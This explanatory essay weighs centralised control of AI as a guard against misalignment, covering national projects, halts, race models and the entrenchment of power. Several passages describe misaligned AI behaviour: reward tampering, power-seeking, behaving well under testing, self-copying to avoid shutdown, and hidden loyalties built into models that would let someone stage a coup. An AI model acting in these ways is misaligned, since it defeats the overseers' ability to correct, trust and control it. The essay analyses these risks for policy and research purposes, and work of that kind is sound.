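# Centralised control of AI as a safeguard against misalignment, and its costs if the risk is smaller than feared

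## What does centralised control of AI mean, and what is it meant to prevent?

Centralised control of AI is any arrangement that gives one authority the final say over who may build or use the most capable AI systems. Its advocates want it mainly as a safeguard against misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Their proposals range from a licensing agency, like those that regulate aircraft, to a worldwide stop on development. A government would have to choose among them without knowing how dangerous misalignment is.

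In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government merges the country's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, into one project under its direct control. The merger might not require the government to nationalise anything. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can compel companies to accept contracts that serve national defence, and can direct the supply of the materials and services the work needs. If the project claimed most of the available computing power in this way, nobody outside it could train a model of comparable size. Whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts is open to dispute. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like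 program" to reach AGI first.

Whoever signed the order would not know how hard it is to make such a system safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written that the difficulty could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Hastings-Woodhouse would make finding out a priority of the project. Its staff would watch whether deception and similar faults become easier or harder to suppress as models grow, and its leaders would keep the option of giving up the race. So under this plan, much of the evidence on whether the merger was needed would come only after it had happened.

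### How a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. It defines control separately, as the developers' ability to predict and steer what the system does. A fully aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

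Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing its goals in directly, and the behaviour that scores well can come to differ from what they wanted. Some of the experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed show this on a small scale. Models that had learned to game simple tasks went on, in a small share of cases, to tamper with the reward itself.

Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance. The fear is about much stronger systems, above all superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Suppose such a system pursues an unintended goal over a long period. Having more money and computing power would help it achieve almost any goal, as would staying switched on, so people who might correct it or shut it down would be obstacles. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, and it is what they mean when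 they call an AI power-seeking. A system that can tell when its developers are testing it could behave well until it no longer needs their approval, and one that can copy itself to other computers would be hard to switch off. By the time its goals became obvious, it might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe the end point as AI that disempowers humanity while pursuing goals at odds with our collective interests, and they think human extinction would be the likely result. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied this danger for many years.

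People could also lose control of AI without any system resisting them, a possibility that Uuk and colleagues leave out of their assessment. Competitive pressure or simple trust may lead people to hand important decisions to AI systems until those decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise.

### Forms of centralised control, from weakest to strongest

In weaker forms of centralised control, companies go on building AI and a public agency decides what they may release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a scheme for the United States, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Export controls act earlier, by restricting which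 foreign buyers can get the specialised chips that training requires. They let a government influence which countries can train large models at all. This is a form of nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

A single project goes further by allowing only one organisation in a country or bloc to train the most capable models. That organisation could be a state laboratory or a private company under government contract. The merger in Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario is a single project. It does not bind anyone abroad, at least at first. But Barnett and Scher, drawing on earlier writing by Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describe a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and aims to establish unilateral control over AI development everywhere.

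States could create an international monopoly by treaty, giving one jointly run organisation the exclusive right to train the most capable systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, proposes something well short of this, a partnership of allied governments and private firms led by the United States. Its reasoning starts from the possibility that a frontier training run will come to need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups, universities and open-source groups would then drop out, and in the West only large technology companies, national governments or an alliance could pay for one.

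A halt is an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable AI. In Barnett and Scher's two-stage version, states first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. States then use it to freeze development until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk, which might take decades of research. Inspectors could check compliance by counting and monitoring chips, because frontier training currently takes many thousands of them.

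*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a milder version, which caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Progress under a cap slows but does not stop, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation. The members would raise the cap in steps as agreed conditions were met. Enforcement could be soft, relying on sanctions and reputational damage, or hard. In one hard design, member states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop the work by withholding its key. Under a halt, the treaty's members jointly have the final say, but only to forbid training beyond the cap, because the cap applies to them too.

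The most extreme form of centralised control is what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify, as could a moral code that spread everywhere and whose followers enforced it on one another. A singleton may contain a great variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and it need not interfere much in daily life.

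Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". All of them would be able to solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races, and Bostrom later argued that some inventions may be too dangerous for a world without that ability. A halt agreed among independent states would not be a singleton by this definition, because the states could still break it or leave it. A misaligned superintelligence that had defeated all opposition would be one, so the concept covers both the catastrophe that centralised control is supposed to prevent and the most extreme form of centralised control. The two differ in who or what is in control and in its goals.

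### Shared rules and a single project

Weak and strong forms of centralised control differ in more than degree. A licensing agency may have great power over AI developers, including the power to refuse a licence, and still leave several of them in business. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that the US government will involve itself heavily in AGI for national security reasons, but says it could do so through defence contracts or public-private partnerships without merging projects. Several projects could continue under a central body whose approval each needs before training a significantly more capable model. This would still be centralised control in the broad sense, because one authority would have the final say.

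The two arrangements differ in how many organisations may train the most capable models. An objection to a single project may depend on there being only one developer. For example, the worry that no outside rivals could check the claims of the project's staff does not apply to an agency that supervises five competing companies. Objections to such an agency, such as doubts about the quality of its tests or its independence from the firms, would not all apply to a state laboratory. An argument against "centralisation" that does not specify which arrangement it concerns can easily seem to count against both when it applies to only one.

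In late 2026, the leading companies mostly proposed shared rules that would leave several developers in place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and would limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI. OpenAI has called for common standards on when development should slow or stop. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want the companies to agree on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has also adopted a rule of its own. It now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

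An arrangement's title and ownership are poor guides to how it should be classified. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump named four officials to lead in October 2026, had no statutory authority when it was announced (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it had no legal power of its own to stop anyone from training a model. US officials had also been considering a public stake in AI (Euronews, 2026, *Public ownership of AI?*), but if a government buys shares in five developers, they can remain five separate developers. A licensing agency that grants only one licence, or a government that steers nearly all the chips to one company, has created a single project, whatever its legal form.

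### High-risk and moderate-risk worlds

The value of centralised control depends on how likely a catastrophe from misaligned AI is. In a high-risk world, misaligned AI very probably causes a catastrophe unless somebody takes drastic steps. In a moderate-risk world, the probability is much smaller but still real. Barnett and Scher believe we are in a high-risk world, and treat loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. The Forethought researchers put the risk from misalignment below 10%, which is closer to the moderate-risk world.

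In the November essay, Amodei objects to this way of talking because it treats the chance of disaster as fixed, when it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. That is a fair warning, but the distinction between high-risk and moderate-risk worlds still holds if each label describes the risk that remains after ordinary precautions such as testing and careful training. Those precautions leave most of the danger in place in a high-risk world and remove most of it in a moderate-risk world.

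Nobody can yet tell whether the risk is as large as feared. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without human help. They rated the evidence for six of the eight as "weakly plausible" and for none as highly plausible. These ratings describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, so "weakly plausible" does not mean unlikely. The ratings were low mainly because the experiments used artificial settings that may not resemble real use; few experiments found the properties absent. The sample also includes only models up to mid-2025, which leaves out more than a year of rapid progress.

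*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on general-purpose AI, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act on thin evidence, they may adopt measures that do nothing or do harm, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society exposed in the meantime. For misalignment, the wait could be very long. Engineers usually learn how dangerous a technology is from accidents, and then repair the design. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this would work with AI more powerful than its makers, since losing control of it would be irreversible. Experiments cannot fully replace accidents as a source of evidence either. To learn whether a highly capable system would escape or deceive its overseers, researchers would need to test it under realistic conditions, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible laboratory could run such a test for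 the most dangerous properties.

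## Would centralised control lower the risk of misaligned AI?

Because there is so little direct evidence about the size of the danger, the case for centralised control has to rest on arguments and models. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) sets out at length an argument that covers every kind of dangerous technology. Two other arguments are specific to AI: each extra developer adds another chance of disaster, and competing developers take less care. All three favour giving somebody the final say over who builds advanced AI, but they support a rule that binds everyone much more strongly than they support a merger of one country's projects.

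### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck. As far as physicists knew in 1933, a nuclear explosion might have needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

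The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Put more exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

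- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
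- People and states have diverse motives. Many want money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A weapon that anyone could build would sooner or later reach people willing to destroy civilisation, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", and the police would not catch all of them in time. A technology that only powerful actors could use might do as much damage without any malice, if each had a strong incentive to use it before the others. Bostrom places a race to superintelligence in this second group. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody who would take greater risks.

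He then considers possible remedies. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Delaying only dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is worth trying, but it fails wherever defence stays harder than attack. Changing people's motives does little against a weapon that a single fanatic can use. He suggests halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Secrecy fails because somebody else will rediscover the idea, and restricting materials fails when they are everywhere. Deterrence does not work on people who accept the punishment, and one state's caution does not make its rivals cautious. That leaves policing strong enough to stop any individual and governance strong enough to bind any state. Some dangers require both, and he thinks the two together would be enough for most.

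Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and says the argument's weight is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", and he leaves others to weigh the overall costs and benefits.

Bostrom's argument calls for a remedy that works against any technology that would by default destroy civilisation, including those nobody has thought of. Guarding against misaligned AI alone requires less. Restricting materials would be hopeless against a weapon made from glass and batteries, but it has helped to keep nuclear weapons to nine states, and frontier AI training still depends on many thousands of specialised chips. As long as that lasts, the main task is to govern a few companies and states, and the universal surveillance that Bostrom describes would add little. Such surveillance would become relevant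 if better algorithms let a small group train a dangerous system on ordinary computers.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. Ćirković argues that engineers can map the technologies that known physics allows, identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them. Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so heavy surveillance could increase the number who would willingly destroy civilisation, the group it was meant to contain. The point about mapping has less force for AI than for unknown weapons, because researchers have already identified superintelligence as a possible danger and disagree about whether it is one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that even in the "semi-anarchic"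 condition, where policing and global governance are limited, it is extremely unlikely that anyone will find a technology that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen leaves open which kind of world we live in, and sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. The closer a reader's view is to the Friendly World Hypothesis, the less centralised control Bostrom's argument can justify.

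### Fewer gambles

The urn analogy also applies to the number of AI projects, if each project that builds advanced AI counts as one draw. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe, and that the projects succeed or fail independently. The probability that five projects all avoid catastrophe is 0.95^5, or 77.4%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 5% with one project, 9.8% with two, 14.3% with three and 22.6% with five. If a single catastrophe would end everything, merging five projects into one removes more than three quarters of the risk, even if the merged project is no more careful than the old ones.

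This result assumes that the projects' failures are independent. Suppose instead that all five projects use essentially the same training method, and that this method either always produces a misaligned superintelligence or never does. Then either all the projects fail or none do, so the total risk stays at 5% however many there are, and merging them doesn't reduce it. The real situation is probably in between, because the leading developers use similar methods but differ in how well they test and how much they hurry.

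A merger reduces the number of gambles only if the merged project launches fewer risky systems than the separate projects would have launched in total. If one project trains five generations of models, and each generation carries an independent 5% risk, the total risk is again 22.6%.

More projects also mean more attempts at a solution. One responsible developer might find a reliable way to align very capable systems and share it, or produce experiments so convincing that every other developer and government changed course. If each of five projects had an independent 20% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 67%. A merged project would have the staff and computers of all five, so its chance would presumably be higher than 20%. How much higher depends on whether alignment research gains more from scale or from variety.

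A shared alignment solution helps only if it arrives before the catastrophe and other developers adopt it. Companies are reluctant to give away commercially valuable research. Very few people could check a technical argument that a system is aligned, although many more would trust a regulator who had checked it. The value of having several projects also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If aligned systems of similar strength could contain a misaligned one, the world might survive one failure among five projects, but if the only project failed, there would be no other systems to contain it. If it is far easier to destroy or extort people than to protect them, having an aligned system three months earlier may not help much. Having a variety of projects is probably worth more while systems are weak enough for the world to recover from a failure, with fewer projects being better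 once a single failure could be final.

### How competition affects safety

The calculation above keeps each project's risk at 5% regardless of what the others do, but competition would probably raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how this happens.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where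 they do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, capability matters little, and a team can overtake more capable ones by dropping precautions.

Consider a team that knows neither its own capability nor anyone else's, and that thinks of cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
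2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
3. Teams go on cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at s = μ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

When this formula applies, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

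| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge of capabilities makes these races more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions. Adding teams also nearly always increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the probability of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

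Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. But their formula for teams without information multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving the enmity does exactly as much good as halving the number of teams. States and companies could reduce enmity without merging, by building trust or agreeing on common aims.

The model also favours centralised control by assuming that a team can always make its AI completely safe by taking enough precautions. A team with no rivals therefore has no reason to run any risk. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, some risk will remain even at the highest level of precaution anyone can reach, and merging the teams can remove only the risk that the race added.

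Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models something closer to today's industry, in which several laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on research into stronger models. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A racing laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, so it will accept another month of delay only if that month greatly reduces the danger. With three laboratories, the month has to lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under a common rule that sets one pace for all of them.

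In Gan's model, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, while under the common rule they take 69. The probability of catastrophe from racing is 75% with three laboratories, 53% with two and 81% with four or five. With three laboratories, the common rule lowers it to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the model's parameters to reproduce it. If the three laboratories start from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The rule therefore removes 69 percentage points of risk in the first case and 21 in the second.

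Gan assumes that the total danger at any given pace is the same however many laboratories there are, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from haste. The danger from having more gambles would add to this. Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, a slower pace would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Short delays achieve much less than long ones. If the rule can delay completion by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

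The results favour a rule on speed that binds every laboratory, which does not require a merger. If only one of the three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster. Even if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability would fall only to 54%, because they would also race harder.

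Competitors may slow down even without an authority over them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that decide at every moment how fast to advance. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a rising safety threshold. In one pattern of play, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races, and both firms pause when they are level and not too far above the threshold. According to Gan's summary, the firms can keep racing for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

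This complicates the case for central control in a high-risk world, since firms that recognise a very large danger have their own reasons to hold back. The model is much less reassuring about firms that underestimate the danger. It also reaches the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information on rivals. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once, so learning a rival's position tells them only how much safety they must give up. Firms that choose repeatedly can watch each other and respond, and presumably each can risk pausing because it would notice if the other did not. Real developers choose repeatedly, so the newer model seems the better guide on this point, and its result is a reason for inspections and disclosure among separate developers.

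### What a merger in the West would change

Neither Gan's model nor Fudenberg and Koh's includes foreign competitors. Forethought considers them in its note on a single Western project, and is far less sure that merging projects would make misalignment less likely.

Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition can also encourage safety. Companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and build safer products when customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would weaken these incentives along with the harmful ones, and it is unclear which are stronger.

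The effect on the race with China is even harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could give the United States a larger lead, which might let it pause for a while at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, possibly more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

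Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme intended to win the race could instead start it. They see three dangers in such a race: the rival could win, the race could lead to war, and humans could lose control of the AI. The danger of war is greater than in older arms races partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger.

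Forethought's best guess is that an American merger would intensify the race with China and would not significantly lower the risk of an AI takeover. This guess could easily be wrong. If China lacked the chips to respond, or the merger went unusually smoothly, the American lead would grow and the pressure to cut corners would ease. A merger would also ease that pressure if regulation proved unable to restrain competing Western companies, because only a merger could then stop them racing.

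Bureaucracy could also affect the risk in either direction. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and lose some of the innovation that comes from separate teams trying different things. People who fear misalignment may welcome slower development, but if a foreign rival keeps its pace, the delay uses up the lead that would have allowed for caution later. Slow approvals and poor management could also delay safety research as much as other work.

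Security matters here because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, and because a theft by China would wipe out much of the American lead. A single project has fewer separate security systems that can fail, and it could draw on the best protection the government has. For example, attackers might have a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project. With three projects, they might have to divide their efforts and have only a 33% chance against each, but their chance of stealing at least one model would be 70%.

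A merger might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks by showing foreign governments that AGI is a strategic priority. If these attacks raised the chance of a theft from the single project above 70%, three projects would have been safer. A very large project would also have more employees and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have a stronger motive. Forethought also sees no reason in principle why the government could not provide or require strong security at several companies.

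A single project may also make a mistake that no other project is there to catch. Bostrom recalls the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its planners assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, and predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The other isotope also contributed, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A second group with different assumptions might have caught the error, although it might also have shared it. If there were several AI projects, one might use a different training method or test and find a fault that the others had missed. A single project could imitate this by paying separate teams to look for errors in each other's conclusions, but its leaders could ignore what the teams found.

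A black ball in Bostrom's urn could be a technology with a hidden risk, which even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would pursue because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the dangers. If misalignment is this kind of risk, centralised control helps only if the authority is better informed or more cautious than the competitors it replaces. Bringing all the evidence together might make it so, but a founding mission to win a race would work against this.

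### Sabotage between states

Foreign governments could try to stop the leading state's project as well as speed up their own work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that they would sabotage any aggressive attempt by one state to dominate through AI. They reason that a rival is in danger if the leading state loses control of its AI, and that if the leading state keeps control, it may gain enough military superiority to threaten the rival's survival. The rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether or not the AI is aligned. It could secretly degrade training runs, attack data centres through computer networks or, at the extreme, bomb them.

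They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. If the deterrence works, no state dares to rush towards superintelligence, and misalignment becomes less likely even though there is no central authority.

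A single national project would be an obvious target for such attacks because it would bring most of a country's frontier work under one organisation and make the country's ambitions plain. Barnett and Scher doubt that deterrence of this kind would be stable. Security at each project would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see its progress and interfere with it. That conflicts with the promise of better security, one of the main attractions of merging. A project that nobody could spy on or disrupt would escape deterrence, and a rival that expected one might strike before its defences were ready.

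### A national project and a halt compared

Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures for AI development on four kinds of catastrophic risk. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue with little government intervention, much as they do now. In "Threat of Sabotage", fear of attack by rivals slows every state's progress. The other two, the US National Project and the "Off Switch" that leads to a halt, are centralised.

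| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who expect near-term superintelligence to escape control by default, and other people would fill in the table differently. Yet despite their worry about misalignment, they rate that risk "High" under both today's arrangements and a national project. A national project would limit misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. But it would still be building superintelligence in a hurry, and it would have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them and turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage before anybody caught up.

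A national project and an international halt therefore need separate assessments, although both give one authority the final say over advanced AI. A halt stops training, so there are fewer gambles of any kind and safety researchers gain time. A national project may reduce the number of domestic competitors while giving the remaining one more resources and a reason to hurry. The race models support a halt fairly directly. They support a national project only if it has no serious foreign rival, or leads by so much that it can act as if it had none.

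The low rating for a halt applies only to a halt already in force. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks and do not regard it as a complete strategy, since someone must eventually decide when and under what conditions development can resume. An attempted halt could also fail partway. If the more careful states stopped while others continued in secret, the governments least willing to wait would end up with the most capable systems.

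## How could the one in control become impossible to remove?

A government that merged its country's AI projects to guard against misalignment would gain a great deal of power that its successors and citizens might never be able to take back. Power is entrenched when nobody can remove or outcompete whoever holds it. A merger could entrench power by giving a few people control of AI that nobody else can match. With that AI, they might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

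### Three ways a merger concentrates power

In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe three ways a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the project's competitors, leave everyone else with less access to advanced AI, and bring the project closer to the government.

Without competitors, one organisation would hold the chips, staff and money that several companies hold now. It would also lose its best-informed critics, rival developers who look for faults in each other's work. Competition pushes developers to assure customers that a model will serve society broadly and won't quietly favour the company that built it. A monopoly would have much less reason to offer such assurances, and few outsiders could check them.

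Access to AI matters because AI may come to do much of the work that protects people's interests, such as legal research, investigation and computer security. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, but a single project could keep its best system for itself. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties would then face a government whose AI was far more capable than any they could buy.

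The project would grow closer to the government partly because officials have limited time. A president can supervise one project much more closely than five companies. The project would gain government resources unrelated to AI, and each side would find it harder to refuse the other.

Hadshar and Davidson do not know how large these effects would be. Careful design could limit them. For example, a law might require the project to license its models to many companies, or bar it from political lobbying. But these limits would be policies that the project's leaders could later abandon, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with a great deal of uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

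### How AI could make a coup easier

A ruler who wants to hold on to power illegally needs many soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decrees, and technicians to keep the networks running. Any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If enough of them do, the attempt fails, so even a dictator has to keep many people reasonably content. This check can work even where courts and elections have stopped working.

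Soldiers and officials can limit a ruler's power by resigning or by refusing orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives. AI that could do their jobs would weaken this limit, because it would not resign or have relatives to protect. A ruler with enough of these systems would need the support of only the people who control them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken both voting and consumer choice, and the influence people have because institutions depend on them. This could happen gradually, without a single project or a planned coup.

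The simplest route to an AI-enabled coup starts inside an existing institution. If the armed forces adopt AI systems that obey whoever heads the chain of command, a president or a general could order those systems to do things that human subordinates would refuse to do. Developers could train the systems to obey only lawful orders, but somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as lawful in a constitutional crisis.

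A person who controls training could also build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests while secretly serving that person. If the army and the civil service both adopted the model, that person might gain control of them without holding any office. The loyalty could outlast the original model, because developers use AI to build later AI, and a disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps build.

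Even without either of these, exclusive access to the most capable AI might be enough to make a small group impossible to remove. The group could use the AI to do the work of a huge expert staff on strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. People outside the group would have no comparable AI to help them notice what was happening or resist it.

A single project would make a coup easier in several ways, according to Forethought. With no competitors, it could keep its best systems private without losing business. Fewer independent experts would be able to discover a hidden loyalty. And because the project would be so close to the government, a plotter would have fewer separate centres of power to win over or defeat.

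### Secrecy and the Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a national programme to reach AGI, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that the Manhattan Project had little democratic oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and they received minimal information. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death made him president.

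The Manhattan Project did not lead to a coup, but the American government still needed enormous numbers of people to gather intelligence, write propaganda and police cities, which an atomic bomb cannot do. Bostrom points out that AGI could automate this work as well as military capabilities, and so might lend itself to a coup. The precedent shows that a democracy can hide a project of this size from nearly all its elected representatives, but it is much weaker evidence that such a project would be harmless.

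The secrecy would also serve a legitimate purpose. A merger is attractive partly because it could offer better protection against theft, which depends in part on limiting how many people know the details. Every inspector or member of Congress with real access is another person a foreign intelligence service might recruit. A project that takes security seriously will therefore tend to exclude the people who could catch its leaders abusing it.

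### How long entrenchment could last

Past dictatorships have not lasted forever. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), notes that Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's. Caplan worries that these regimes may have been short-lived by accident, in which case future totalitarians could learn from their mistakes.

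Caplan identifies succession as the key to a regime's survival, since the next leader may not share the founder's convictions. Rival states make succession harder to manage. A totalitarian state that competes with freer countries must expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously far behind, and that exposure can destroy their faith in the system. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the main political danger is movement towards world government.

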